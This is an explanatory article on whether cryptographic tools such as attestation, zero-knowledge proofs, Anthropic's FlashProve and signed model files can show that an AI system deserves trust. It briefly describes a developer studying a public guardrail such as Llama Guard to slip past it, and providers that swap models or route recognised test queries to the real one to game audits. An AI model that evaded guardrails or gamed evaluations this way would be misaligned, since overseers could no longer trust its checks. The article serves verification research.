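# Trust and safety in AI: whether cryptographic evidence can show that a system deserves confidence

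## What trust, trustworthiness and safety mean, and what a cryptographic proof states

Cryptographic evidence about an artificial intelligence (AI) system is data that lets an outsider check a statement about the system by calculation instead of taking the operator's word for it. It includes digital signatures, signed reports from security hardware (remote attestations), and zero-knowledge proofs, which show that someone carried out a computation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. People want such evidence because most users reach a model over a network, on machines they cannot inspect, and the company running it often keeps the model's weights (the trained numbers that determine its answers) secret. Users might not notice if the company answered with a cheaper model than the one it advertises, or left out a safety filter. Independent audits, certification against published standards,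 and provenance records, which document where a file came from, also address this problem.

Whether cryptographic evidence can show that a system deserves confidence depends on what "deserves confidence" means, and trust, trustworthiness and safety are different things. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two systems that read chest scans for signs of cancer. System A misreads one scan in 10,000, and its maker publishes nothing about it, not even test results or a way to tell which version is running. System B misreads one scan in 50, but each reading comes with a cryptographic proof of exactly which version of the software produced it. Over 20,000 scans a year, A makes about two mistakes and B about 400.

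A system is safe if it causes no unacceptable harm in the conditions in which people use it, whether or not anyone can show this. Ross Anderson (2020), in *What Is Security Engineering?*, defines safety more briefly as freedom from accidents. If the hospital can tolerate two misreadings a year but not 400, A is safe there and B is not, even though all of B's proofs are valid. A might still be unsafe in a clinic with an older scanner, even if nobody had altered the system.

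Trustworthiness is also a property of the system. A trustworthy system deserves the trust that someone might place in it, which takes more than being harmless. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Simion and Kelp, 2023) argues that a thing is trustworthy to the degree that it is disposed to meet its obligations, and that a machine's obligations come from its function. For example, a self-driving car that never agrees to take anyone anywhere will not run anybody over, but it is still not trustworthy. The paper also describes a cancer-detection system whose design leaves it unable to recognise the simplest tumours. This system would pass a check that only compared the running software with the official design, but it still fails to meet its obligations, because finding simple tumours is part of its function.

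Trust, by contrast, is an attitude of the person who trusts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, we usually trust someone to do a particular thing, and in doing so we accept that they may let us down. Reliance is weaker. People who rely on an alarm clock are disappointed when it breaks, but not betrayed. Some philosophers, including Ryan (2020) in *In AI We Trust*, conclude that we can rely on a machine but never trust it.

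System A may deserve a radiologist's trust, but the radiologist may trust it only because a salesman was charming. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, this trust is well-grounded, because the system deserves it, but not justified, because good evidence does not support it. Demonstrated trustworthiness would supply that justification, since it means that the person who has to decide can see evidence that the system deserves trust.

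The two systems can illustrate every combination of safe or unsafe with shown or not shown. As sold, A is safe and nobody outside the company can tell. Now let the hospital run A on 3,000 scans whose correct diagnosis it already knows, and suppose A gets all of them right. A system that erred once in 1,000 scans or more often would manage such a clean run less than 5 percent of the time, so the hospital has fair evidence that A does better than that. A has become safe and shown to be safe without changing at all. For B a much smaller trial is enough. On 200 known scans it would be expected to make four mistakes, and the chance that it makes none is under 2 percent. After the trial B is unsafe and shown to be unsafe, which is a great improvement from the hospital's point of view, because the hospital can send it back. Before the trial B was unsafe with nobody the wiser, in spite of all its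 proofs, since the proofs were about the version number and the danger lay in the error rate. (The arithmetic assumes that the trial scans resemble the ones still to come.)

People can misplace mistrust as well as trust, as the philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued for many years. Her lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* compares the investors who handed billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff with the parents who refused the MMR vaccine and so exposed children to measles. A hospital that buys B because it is impressed by the proofs repeats the investors' mistake. One that rejects A because its maker is silent makes a mistake like the parents', but a more excusable one, because the hospital had no evidence to ignore. In *AI and Trust*, the security technologist Schneier (2025) expects the investors' mistake to be common with AI, with people using and trusting these systems even though they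 are not trustworthy.

In her BBC Reith Lecture *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, O'Neill (2002) argued that people place trust well when they can trace a specific claim to a specific source and check it, and that a flood of uncheckable disclosure does little to help them. Cryptographic evidence supports this kind of tracing and checking unusually well. O'Neill also remarked that "where we have guarantees or proofs, we don't need to trust", and that all guarantees are incomplete. Both remarks apply to cryptographic proofs. A valid proof removes the need to trust the operator about the one statement it covers, but the user remains as dependent as before for everything else, and the proof adds some new dependencies.

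Confusingly, security engineers also call such dependencies "trusted". Anderson uses a definition from the US National Security Agency (NSA), under which a trusted component is one whose failure can break the system's security policy, and a trustworthy component is one that will not fail. An NSA employee who sells secret keys to a foreign diplomat is trusted but not trustworthy, in Anderson's example. A careful designer wants few trusted components, because any of them can compromise security. Anderson also warns that people draw the boundary of a "system" in different places. A vendor tends to mean the product, while a business has to consider the product together with its applications, staff and customers. Anderson knows of many systems that were certified as secure because their hardware was secure, and then broke badly once a particular application ran on them.

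### Hashes, signatures and commitments

The methods below rely on a few simple tools. One is the hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash, often 256 bits long. Anyone with the file can recompute its hash. If a single bit of the file changes, so does the hash, and for the functions in current use, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. Two people can therefore check whether they hold the same model by comparing the hashes of its weights, even though the weights may fill hundreds of gigabytes.

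A hash does not show who published it, but a digital signature can. The signer uses a private key to compute a signature for a message and publishes the matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this message, but not whether the message is true. To find out whose public key it is, the checker usually looks at a certificate, which identifies the key's owner and is signed with another key. That key may have its own certificate, but the chain must end at a key that the checker accepts without one.

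A commitment is a published value that fixes a secret without revealing it. A simple way to make one is to join the secret to a long random string, hash the two together and publish the result. The publisher cannot later produce a different secret that fits, and outsiders cannot work out the secret from the hash. Without the random string, anyone who knew that the secret was either "yes" or "no" could hash both words and see which one matched. If a company commits to its model's weights on Monday and its later evidence refers to the same commitment, it cannot swap the weights by Friday without being found out, whether the original weights were good or bad.

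### Remote attestation

Remote attestation depends on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a chip or cloud machine that isolates a program from the rest of the machine and can sign a statement of what it has loaded. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) sets out the procedure for a developer who runs an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) and promises that a public safety filter, or guardrail, checks its work. The developer wants to keep the agent private, and the user wants to know that the filter ran. A public program f, which contains the filter, takes a public input x and a secret input s and returns an output r.

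1. The TEE loads f into its isolated area and computes a hash m of the program's code. Engineers call m the measurement.
2. The program runs on the user's input and the secret, and returns r = f(x, s).
3. The program computes Hash(x, r), which ties the question to the answer, and passes it to the TEE.
4. The TEE puts m and Hash(x, r) into one document and signs it with a key that the platform protects. Certificates connect this key to the platform's maker, for example Amazon or Intel.
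5. The user, or someone acting for the user, checks the signature and its certificates, computes the expected measurement from the published source code of f and compares it with m, and finally hashes the x and r in hand and compares that with the signed value.

If everything matches, the checker has learned that this exact program ran inside a genuine TEE and returned r when given x, but next to nothing about s. In the system that Jin and colleagues built, s is the developer's private agent. The measurement does not cover it, so the evidence is consistent with any agent, as long as the filter stood between it and the user. Similarly, if the scan-reading weights in a case like System B are the secret input, the signed measurement of the surrounding program would not show which weights the program used. To show that, the program would also have to hash the weights and include the hash in the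 signed data, and the hospital would need to compare it with the hash the maker published for that version.

Jin and colleagues tested whether their system detects tampering. In ten trials they changed a line of the filter's code, in a hundred they altered a random byte of the signed document, and in another hundred they altered the answer shown to the user. The check caught the change every time. Producing an attestation took about 98 milliseconds and checking one about 5, while running inside the TEE slowed the agent and the filter by 25 to 38 percent. These trials confirm that the comparisons in step 5 work when the hardware is not compromised, but they did not test attacks on the hardware itself.

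A genuine document can also be old. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is a general description of attestation from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. In one remedy it describes, the checker sends an unpredictable number, called a nonce, which the device must include in what it signs. A document containing the nonce must have been signed after the nonce was created. Because the signed hash here covers the user's question, a user can get the same protection by adding a random string to the question.

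Birkholz and colleagues also separate roles that the basic procedure combines. The device produces evidence, a verifier appraises it, and a relying party, such as the hospital, decides what to do with the verdict. The verifier needs reference values, the measurements that count as acceptable, and these commonly come from the manufacturer. The specification states that attestation can establish that a system is in a good state "for some value of 'good'". Somebody has to choose that value, and a system can pass the check even if the value is badly chosen. Anderson describes this type of failure in the attacks of September 11, 2001, when the airport screeners did their job but the rules allowed knives with blades of up to three inches.

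Measurement also has to start with a component that nothing else has measured. In a typical computer, this is a small program in read-only memory. It measures the loader that starts the operating system, the loader measures the core of the operating system, and the core can then measure an application. Each stage records its measurement of the next before starting it. The first component is called a root of trust, because the checker has only the assurance of the manufacturer or some other party that it is sound. In the experiments of Jin and colleagues, that assurance comes from Amazon, whose cloud software they trust to measure the code correctly and to keep the signing keys secret.

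### Zero-knowledge proofs

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs, which need no special chip, in the 1980s. FBK's online guide *Zero-Knowledge Proofs* lists the properties that every such proof must have. Completeness means that if the statement is true and both sides follow the rules, the checker ends up convinced. Soundness means that if the statement is false, a cheat has only a negligible chance of convincing the checker. Zero knowledge means that the checker learns only that the statement is true.

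A classroom illustration uses two balls, one red and one green, and a colour-blind checker who doubts that they differ. The checker holds the balls behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. The prover then says whether they were swapped. If the balls really differ, the prover is right every time, which is completeness. If they are identical, the prover can only guess, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million, which is soundness. The checker ends up sure that the balls differ but does not know which one is red.

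A cryptographic proof about a model makes a statement about arithmetic. Suppose a very small network multiplies its input by a secret weight w = 3 and adds a secret number b = 2. The company publishes a commitment to the pair. A client sends the input 5 and receives 17. The company then proves that it knows two numbers that match the published commitment and satisfy 5w + b = 17. To do so, it breaks the calculation into two steps, t = 5w and r = t + b, commits to the intermediate value t as well, and proves that each step holds without opening any of the commitments. *zkComposer* (2026) describes the same scheme for real networks, in which the server runs the model with its secret weights, commits to the weights and intermediate results, and sends the answer with a proof that all the constraints linking input to output are satisfied. A large language model needs billions of such steps for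 each word it produces.

Almost any answer could come from some set of weights, so proving that such weights exist tells the client almost nothing. The company needs to prove that it knows such weights and that they are the ones it committed to. Cryptographers therefore ask for a proof of knowledge, in which, as the US standards institute NIST explains, the prover demonstrates possession of secret information (the witness) that is consistent with some public data. The method also applies to training. *ZKBoost* (2026) defines a proof for XGBoost, a widely used method that builds predictions out of many decision trees. Anyone who produces a valid proof must know a dataset and a model that the stated training procedure derives from it. The proof reveals nothing about either beyond the commitments, and it does not show whether the dataset was any good.

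A zero-knowledge proof does not hide what the public output reveals. In the small network, a client that sends a second input, 6, and receives 20 can find w = 3 by subtraction, and then b = 2, even though the proofs leak nothing.

### What each method asks one to assume

The alternative to both methods is to trust the operator. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), a study of how an auditor might check an AI system whose details stay secret, uses ordinary execution as its baseline, which adds no cryptographic overhead but requires the auditor to trust the operator completely.

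Attestation moves that trust to the hardware maker. According to *FlashProve-Next* (2026), the user now depends on the chip vendor's root keys, its firmware (the software built into the chip) and the chip's resistance to side channels (leaks through timing or power use, for example). In exchange, attestation adds little computation. In figures collected in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, two older image-recognition networks required 1.05 to 2.13 times the work of ordinary execution.

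With a zero-knowledge proof, the user no longer has to trust the operator or a chip vendor about the computation. The user must still assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for a cheat to solve, and that the software which writes and checks the proofs has no serious bugs. Some proof systems also need a trusted setup, a preparatory step that produces secret values. Users of these systems must trust that someone destroyed those values, since anyone who kept them could forge proofs. Other systems, including the one in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025), don't need this setup. On assumptions alone, zero-knowledge proofs are clearly the stronger evidence.

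Cryptographic proofs also take far longer to produce than the responses they cover. *zkComposer* reports that a proof system called zkGPT needed 147.7 seconds to prove a response of 64 tokens (word fragments) on a machine with 192 processor cores. The same machine had generated the response in 94.55 milliseconds, so the proof took about 1,560 times as long. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of technical measures for governing AI systems in operation, found that none of the four vendors it examined sold such proofs as a product, and it rated the method as still requiring research and development.

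Full zero-knowledge proofs of a model's answers generally work with whole numbers or fixed-point ones, whereas commercial models run on rounded decimal numbers, in formats chosen for speed. As *FlashProve-Next* points out, the proofs therefore cover the behaviour of a stand-in for the model. The two usually agree, but on long texts, or where two candidate words are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can lead them to different answers. An honest company then cannot prove an answer that its model really produced, so completeness holds only for the stand-in. Attestation avoids this problem because the TEE measures the software that actually runs. A buyer may thus have to choose between a mathematically strong statement about a close copy of the model and a statement about the model itself whose reliability depends on the chip.

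### Four kinds of claim

Each of these tools produces evidence for a specific statement, and disputes about them are often about which statement the evidence supports. Four kinds of statement are common, and the hospital's System B can illustrate each.

An identity claim is a statement that a model or file is a particular one, for example that the weights on a hospital's server are version 4.2, whose hash the maker published. A hash and a signature are enough to check it. A process claim is a statement that a particular program ran on particular inputs and gave a particular output, for example that version 4.2 received Tuesday's scan and returned "no tumour". Attestations and zero-knowledge proofs of a model's answers are evidence for process claims. So is a proof of training, where the inputs are the data and the output is the model.

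A test claim states that a particular model obtained a particular result on a particular test, for example that version 4.2 read 4,900 of 5,000 reference scans correctly. In cryptographic terms, this is a process claim repeated 5,000 times, plus the marking and the counting. A proof can cover all of these steps, but it doesn't establish that the answer key is correct. If the hospital that supplied the scans had recorded wrong diagnoses, the proof would still be valid.

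A behaviour claim is that the system will act acceptably in use, including on inputs nobody has tried. Here, the claim would be that version 4.2 will misread tolerably few of next year's patient scans. Cryptography applies directly to identity, process and test claims because each concerns an existing file or a finished computation, which can be hashed, signed or proved. Next year's scans do not exist yet, so a behaviour claim about them must be inferred from past computations, unless a separate mathematical proof covers every input the system could meet. Signing the past computations does not strengthen that inference.

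Even faultless cryptography can fall far short of showing that a system is safe. One of the filters that Jin and colleagues attested was Llama Guard 3, a model that sorts text into safe and unsafe. Users of their system can verify that the filter checked a given answer. However, it caught 54 percent of the unsafe examples in their test conversations, and a malicious developer can study the public filter and learn to get past it. Jin and colleagues ask that nobody advertise such a proof as a proof of safety.

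## The case for proving which model answered and where it came from

Customers who buy access to a language model over a network have to trust, without being able to see for themselves, that the advertised model wrote the reply, that nobody altered it on the way, and that the company deleted their question afterwards. Supporters of cryptographic evidence want to replace as much of this trust as possible with something the customer can check, and they can argue for this without any theory of what makes an AI system safe. For example, if a hospital tests version 4.2 of a scan reader and the supplier goes back to version 3 a week later because it is cheaper to run, the test results no longer describe the software that reads the scans.

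### Substituted models

Suppose a reseller charges $10 for a million tokens from a large model that costs it $8 to run, while a small model would cost it $1. Its profit rises from $2 to $9 on every million tokens it secretly sends to the small model. The two models give similar answers to easy questions, so few customers notice. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of swap as its example of what a dishonest host might do. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) adds the case of an attacker who tampers with the text on its way to the user, and warns that even high-quality answers don't reliably show which model wrote them.

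In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared replies from 31 commercial endpoints that advertised Meta's Llama models with replies from the original weights, which anyone can download. (An endpoint is the address at which a provider offers one model.) At 11 of the 31, the replies differed by more than chance would explain. This need not mean fraud, because providers often round a model's weights to fewer bits to save memory, or add their own instructions to the prompt, and may honestly think of the result as the same model.

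Unofficial resellers seem to be worse. *Half the 'AI APIs' You're Buying Are Lying to You* (2026) reports that 45.83 percent of the "shadow APIs" in a March 2026 audit, which resell access to well-known commercial models, failed a check of the model's identity. The check looked for a characteristic pattern, or fingerprint, in the answers. A failure is good evidence that something other than the advertised model replied, though it does not show what.

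Evaluators also cannot confirm that the model they tested is the one the public gets. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LMArena, a public ranking in which people vote between pairs of anonymous answers, and it took second place. Meta disclosed in small print that it had tuned this version for conversation, but it released a different version for download. When LMArena ranked the released version, it came in around thirtieth.

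Statistical comparison caught some of these cases, but it needs many queries and a genuine copy of the model to compare against, which outsiders don't have when the weights are secret. A provider that recognises the test queries can also send them to the real model and everyone else's to the cheaper one.

### Broken promises about stored data

A promise to delete prompts is even harder to check, since keeping a copy doesn't change the reply. OpenRouter, a company that passes requests from a single interface to many providers, labels some endpoints as offering zero data retention (ZDR), meaning no routine storage after processing. The retention policies listed in its documentation come from each provider's own terms.

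Researchers at the security company Dragos tested such promises from the outside. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), they sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services over several months. Each prompt contained a unique web address and a set of fake keys to an empty account on Amazon's cloud service. Nobody had a legitimate reason to use the keys, so if someone logged in with one, the researchers knew that this person had read a prompt and which one it was.

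At least three providers showed signs of a leak, and none knew about it until the researchers contacted them. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), the Chinese edition of the same article, reports that intruders at one provider took every request the researchers sent during several short periods, and that someone tried some of the keys within hours. At the other two, the stolen requests included some marked ZDR. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, quotes the remark that "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside".

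Some of the problems did not involve an intruder. One Chinese AI laboratory's systems extracted the web addresses from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, and from about two thirds of those marked ZDR (zero data retention) or "do not collect". After OpenRouter's announcement, the Chinese developer MiniMax explained that its security monitoring had saved addresses from some forwarded requests, including ZDR ones, and had automatically visited some of them. It has since switched this off on the forwarding routes it identified and deleted the saved addresses. It found no other disclosure of prompts or replies to third parties in the requests it examined.

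According to OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), the company removed three providers and withdrew the ZDR label from 125 endpoints, in some cases only as a precaution. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

If someone uses a planted key, that proves a leak, but an unused key doesn't rule one out. The provider may have deleted the prompt as promised, or a thief may have read it and been too careful to try the key. The evidence also arrives weeks or months late, whereas a customer wants it before sending a confidential question.

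### FlashProve

In November 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that proves which weights produced a reply. Anthropic built it with collaborators from several institutions, including EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion weights. Each token passes through only some of the model's parts, so about 17 billion weights are active at a time.

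The system works in four steps:

1. The provider computes a commitment to the weights and publishes it. This takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment then covers roughly 16 million requests. Each client downloads 6.5 MB of data once.
2. The client sends a prompt, and the provider's ordinary servers answer it.
3. The prover, a separate program, takes the finished prompt and reply and runs them through the committed weights again, recording the computation and producing a proof. A model has to write a reply one token at a time, but it can process a finished text all at once, and FlashProve saves work by doing this for many requests together.
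4. The client's software takes the commitment, the prompt, the reply and the proof, and accepts or rejects. It needs neither the weights nor a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large models.

The proof is a zkSNARK, or "zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge". "Succinct" means that checking the proof takes far less work than repeating the computation, and "non-interactive" means that the provider sends a single message instead of answering questions. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) describes how the system builds this message from an interactive oracle proof and hash functions. In an interactive oracle proof, the prover encodes the record of the computation so that one false step corrupts a large part of the encoding, and the checker reads the encoding at a few random places. If a false step corrupted a quarter of the places, 100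 random reads would all miss the corruption with probability 0.75^100, or about one in three trillion.

To avoid a back-and-forth with the checker, the prover first commits to the encoded record with hashes. A further hash of those commitments determines which places the checker reads, so a dishonest prover cannot choose them. Anthropic expects this construction to withstand quantum computers too, because it relies on hash functions rather than the mathematical problems that such machines are known to solve quickly.

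On a single H100, a common data-centre GPU from Nvidia, the prover handles about 110 tokens a second. A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB and takes about 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Reaching 110 tokens a second requires a batch of 24 requests, which takes nearly four minutes. A request on its own runs at about 17 tokens a second, so the client would wait a minute for the proof. This is still far faster than the only earlier proof for the same model, which took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

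Proving a reply still costs far more than producing it. Anthropic compared the prover with vLLM, a popular program for serving models, running Maverick on eight H100s. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as serving across the runs, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. If a reply costs a tenth of a cent to produce, its proof costs another seven to nine cents. A service that answered a million requests of this size a day would also generate almost 19 terabytes of proofs.

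Instead of proving every reply, a provider could store its finished requests and let customers choose a random one in every 100 for proof after seeing the replies. Proving would then add 72 to 94 percent to the cost of serving. A provider that used the wrong model for all of a customer's 1,000 requests would almost certainly be caught, since its chance of escaping detection would be 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about one in 23,000. If it used the wrong model for only 50 of them, it would escape about 60 percent of the time, so sampling is a weak defense against rare, targeted swaps.

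Anthropic describes the work, which has considerable limits, as "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda". A request can contain at most 1,024 tokens, or perhaps 750 words, and many real conversations are much longer. The measurements used a version of Maverick with its weights rounded to 4 bits, so the proofs apply to that version and not a more precise one.

Another limitation is that Claude helped to build the proof system, FlashProve, and people can find its design choices hard to audit. The team therefore stated and proved the main security guarantees in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The release includes a fast checker for daily use and a slow reference checker written in Lean. The two agreed on every test proof. But FlashProve exists in three versions (the paper, the formal protocol in Lean and the code that runs), and Anthropic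 does not promise that all three match, so somebody has to read the Lean statements and compare them by hand. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematicians' guide to interpreting such work, similarly advises that Lean code in general is an important signal, but that when an AI wrote it, readers need to run some tests before relying on it.

The prover program has not been formally verified, which is a greater risk to the provider than to the customer. A sound checker protects the customer by rejecting false statements no matter what software produced them. But a faulty prover could fail to prove the provider's honest replies, or leak information about the secret weights it is supposed to hide.

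When all the parts work, FlashProve supports the claim that the weights behind a particular commitment produced a particular reply to a particular prompt. The commitment has no name attached, so somebody still has to establish which model it stands for. An evaluator can do this by asking for proofs during testing and publishing the commitment with the results. Customers whose replies come with proofs for the same commitment then know that they are using the model the evaluator tested. Regulators could also check that a data centre serves only approved models, which is one of the uses Anthropic has in mind. But David (in Somerville) (2026) judges in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools are not yet ready to deploy for international agreements to restrict AI development.

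### Serving from protected hardware

FlashProve would not have helped the customers whose prompts leaked, because a proof that a computation took place does not show that nobody kept a copy of the input. Serving a model from a trusted execution environment can address both verification and privacy, and companies already sell this as "private inference".

*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how these services work. The client's software checks the machine's attestation, then encrypts the prompt so that only that machine can read it. A program on the machine decrypts the prompt and passes it to the model, which runs on a GPU with its own protections. Public logs can record which code ran on which day so that auditors can examine it later. If the published code contains no instruction to save prompts, the attestation is evidence that the provider keeps its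 zero-data-retention (ZDR) promise. If the signed data includes a hash of the model's weights, the attestation also shows which model answered.

Phala, NEAR AI and Venice market themselves on private inference. The market is small. Miller estimates that such providers carry at most 0.5 percent of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that OpenRouter processes each day. Large developers are also interested. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference, and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a design in which only servers that can prove they are trustworthy can read users' data. The design also protects Anthropic's model weights from theft.

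Different systems leave the checking to different parties. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* quotes Google's technical brief on its Private AI Compute service, in which a machine receives its credentials only after "validation of the node's attestation against internal reference values". In that step Google checks its own machines against its own list. This can stop an intruder who has altered a server, but it gives a customer who doubts Google no evidence to examine.

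Protected hardware slows a model far less than a full proof does. Jin and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 40 percent, while FlashProve multiplies GPU time by 72 or more. The workloads differed, but the gap is too wide for that to matter. Protected hardware also has no 1,024-token cap. But the customer has to trust the chip maker, whose hardware researchers have broken before, and all the software inside the protected machine.

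A provider can also switch the protection off. Miller reports that the breached server at one private-inference company was running in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE. A client that required a valid attestation before sending data should have rejected that server. At another company, the hardware worked, but attackers got in through a flaw in the software it protected. Volunteers had already noticed part of the weakness while reviewing the company's published code, which an ordinary provider would not have released.

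Other researchers are looking for mathematical evidence that takes less computation. *TOPLOC* describes a method in which the provider sends a compact hash of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing a reply. The hash tolerates the tiny rounding differences between types of GPU but changes when the provider alters the model, the prompt or the numerical precision. In the tests it caught every such change and raised no false alarms. But the checker has to run the same model to recompute the activations, so a customer cannot use the method when the weights are secret. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, reduce the computation by checking only samples of the model's work, which provides less certainty than a full proof. Pal and colleagues build verification on methods that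 keep a user's prompt private, which adds little computation.

### Signed model files

All of this evidence leads back to a particular set of weights, so it also matters where those weights came from. Many organisations download models from public websites and run them on their own machines. An attacker who can replace the file on the website, or publish a convincing copy under a similar name, can add a hidden fault to the model.

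Model signing uses the hashes and signatures that software publishers have used for decades. A large model usually consists of dozens of files, including the weights, the vocabulary and the settings. The publisher hashes each file, puts the hashes in a list called a manifest, and signs the manifest. The downloader recomputes the hashes and checks the signature. Because the signature covers the whole list, the downloader can detect whether an attacker has combined genuine weights with altered settings or with files from an older version.

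The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing AI models in 2025. It can use Sigstore, a free service that lets publishers sign without having to guard a private key for years. A publisher logs in with an existing account, receives a certificate that expires within minutes, signs the model, and records the signature in a public log. If a thief signs something in the publisher's name, the publisher can find the entry in the log.

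Publishers can bind other statements to the hash in the same way. The maker of the scan reader might sign a statement that the file with this hash is version 4.2, which the company built by training a certain public model on scans from three hospitals. A developer could also attach a test score. Anyone who holds the file can find the statements about it, and nobody can move a favorable statement to a different file, because the hash would no longer match.

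The signature supports the claim that these are the files the publisher released. The other statements are only as reliable as the people who signed them. If the company trained its model on scans from one hospital but wrote "three", the signature would still verify. It would, however, establish who was responsible for the false statement, which an unsigned web page does not.

### Proofs of training

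A proof of training would let a sceptic check the company's statement about its data. The developer commits to the dataset, the starting weights and the final weights, and then proves that the stated training procedure produces those final weights from that dataset and those starting weights. If the proof covers every step from random starting weights onwards, it also shows that no data outside the committed dataset influenced the model. The developer can then prove that a particular patient's records are not in that dataset, and so were not used in training.

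Researchers have built proofs of training only for small models. ZKBoost covers decision trees, which are much simpler than language models. Kaizen, a system presented by Abbaszadeh and colleagues in 2024, handles neural networks. On an image-recognition network with 10 million weights, it needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images. At that rate, a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years to prove, and Maverick has 40,000 times as many weights. For language models, existing systems can prove only light fine-tuning, in which the developer trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. Proofs of training for the largest models are still only a proposal. Their designers aim for an overhead of a few percent because they doubt that developers would accept more.

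Proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, needs less computation because it does not use zero-knowledge proofs. The developer saves copies of the weights at regular intervals during training and records the order of the training data. An inspector picks a few intervals at random, repeats the training between one saved copy and the next, and compares the results. Different chips round numbers differently, so the inspector has to accept small discrepancies. Later researchers showed that someone could forge records that stay within this tolerance. The inspector also needs to see the weights and the data, which a company may refuse to allow.

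Even a perfect proof of training would not show that this was the only model the developer trained.

### Content credentials

A person who finds an image online has no commitment or prompt to check it against, and may not know a model was involved. Content credentials are provenance records for such outputs. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded in 2021.

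A camera, editing program or image generator that supports the standard writes a short list of statements about the file, such as that an AI model generated it on a certain date. The tool hashes the image and the statements, signs the result and attaches it to the file. An editing program can add its own signed record that refers to the earlier one, so a viewer can follow the history from the original to the published version. If someone alters the pixels without adding a record, the image no longer matches the hash.

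For an AI-generated image, a valid credential supports the claim that the file came from the named company's tool and that the company vouches for the attached statements. This claim is weaker than a process claim backed by FlashProve or an attestation, because the viewer takes the company's word for what happened inside the tool. A credential takes almost no resources to produce, so companies can attach one to every image.

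A viewer can conclude very little from a missing credential. Screenshots omit it, many websites discard it when they compress an image, and someone who wants to pass off a generated picture as a photograph can simply remove it. Some companies make removal harder by adding an invisible watermark that links to a stored copy of the credential. Credentials are therefore more useful to honest publishers who want to show where their material came from than to anyone trying to catch forgers.

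A valid credential can also mislead. If someone displays a generated picture on a good screen and photographs it with a camera that signs its images, the credential will correctly record that the camera took the photograph, but viewers may conclude that the scene was real.

### Numbers and the physical world

The photographed screen illustrates an objection that Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist at Cambridge, raises against his own research. In *Announcing the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI)* (Kleppmann, 2026), he imagines a reader protesting that cryptography can only prove "the relationship between one number and another number". It can prove that a hash matches a file, or that an output follows from an input and some weights, but the objection is that this doesn't seem to establish anything about a factory.

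The Centre, which started with a £2.4 million grant from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is trying to answer this question. Its standard example is a manufacturer whose AI agent is looking for a supplier. A supplier's agent replies that the supplier's production meets the specification, its carbon footprint is low and its finances are sound. The records that would confirm this are confidential, and sending a human auditor to every candidate would take too long. CCTI hypothesises that cryptographic proofs would let such agents check each other's claims and reach agreements they could not otherwise reach.

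Kleppmann argues that a fact nobody can observe directly may follow from many facts that somebody has recorded and signed. His example is a company that claims to make steel with hydrogen and renewable electricity instead of coal. A sample of the metal may reveal the process, but not how the hydrogen was made. The company's bank, however, has a list of its payments, and a tool called TLSNotary can prove that the list came from the bank's website. Each payment matches an invoice, and the invoices can include data about the product and its emissions that the suppliers have backed with their own proofs. A zero-knowledge proof then combines this evidence to show, without revealing any prices, that the company bought plenty of hydrogen and renewable power and no coke, the coal-based fuel used in blast furnaces.

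The link between payments and steel comes from engineering. Suppose a tonne of steel made this way needs 55 kilograms of hydrogen. A company that sold 1,000 tonnes of steel but paid for only 20 tonnes of hydrogen, instead of 55, cannot have made it all as claimed. Kleppmann adds that the company must also prove it is not reselling someone else's dirty steel. If it can do all of this, he considers the result "compelling evidence", a weaker claim than "proof".

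This is a good answer, but it works by adding sources that someone has to trust, such as the bank's certificate, the sensors and the suppliers. Kleppmann also lists certification bodies among the possible sources. This fits awkwardly with the Centre's stated aim of verifying claims "without trusted intermediaries". The method is weakest for claims that something did not happen. A company with a second bank account could pay for its coke from there, and the proof about the first account would remain valid. The method does make lying laborious, because a cheat has to keep the evidence from banks, suppliers and meters consistent with the same false story.

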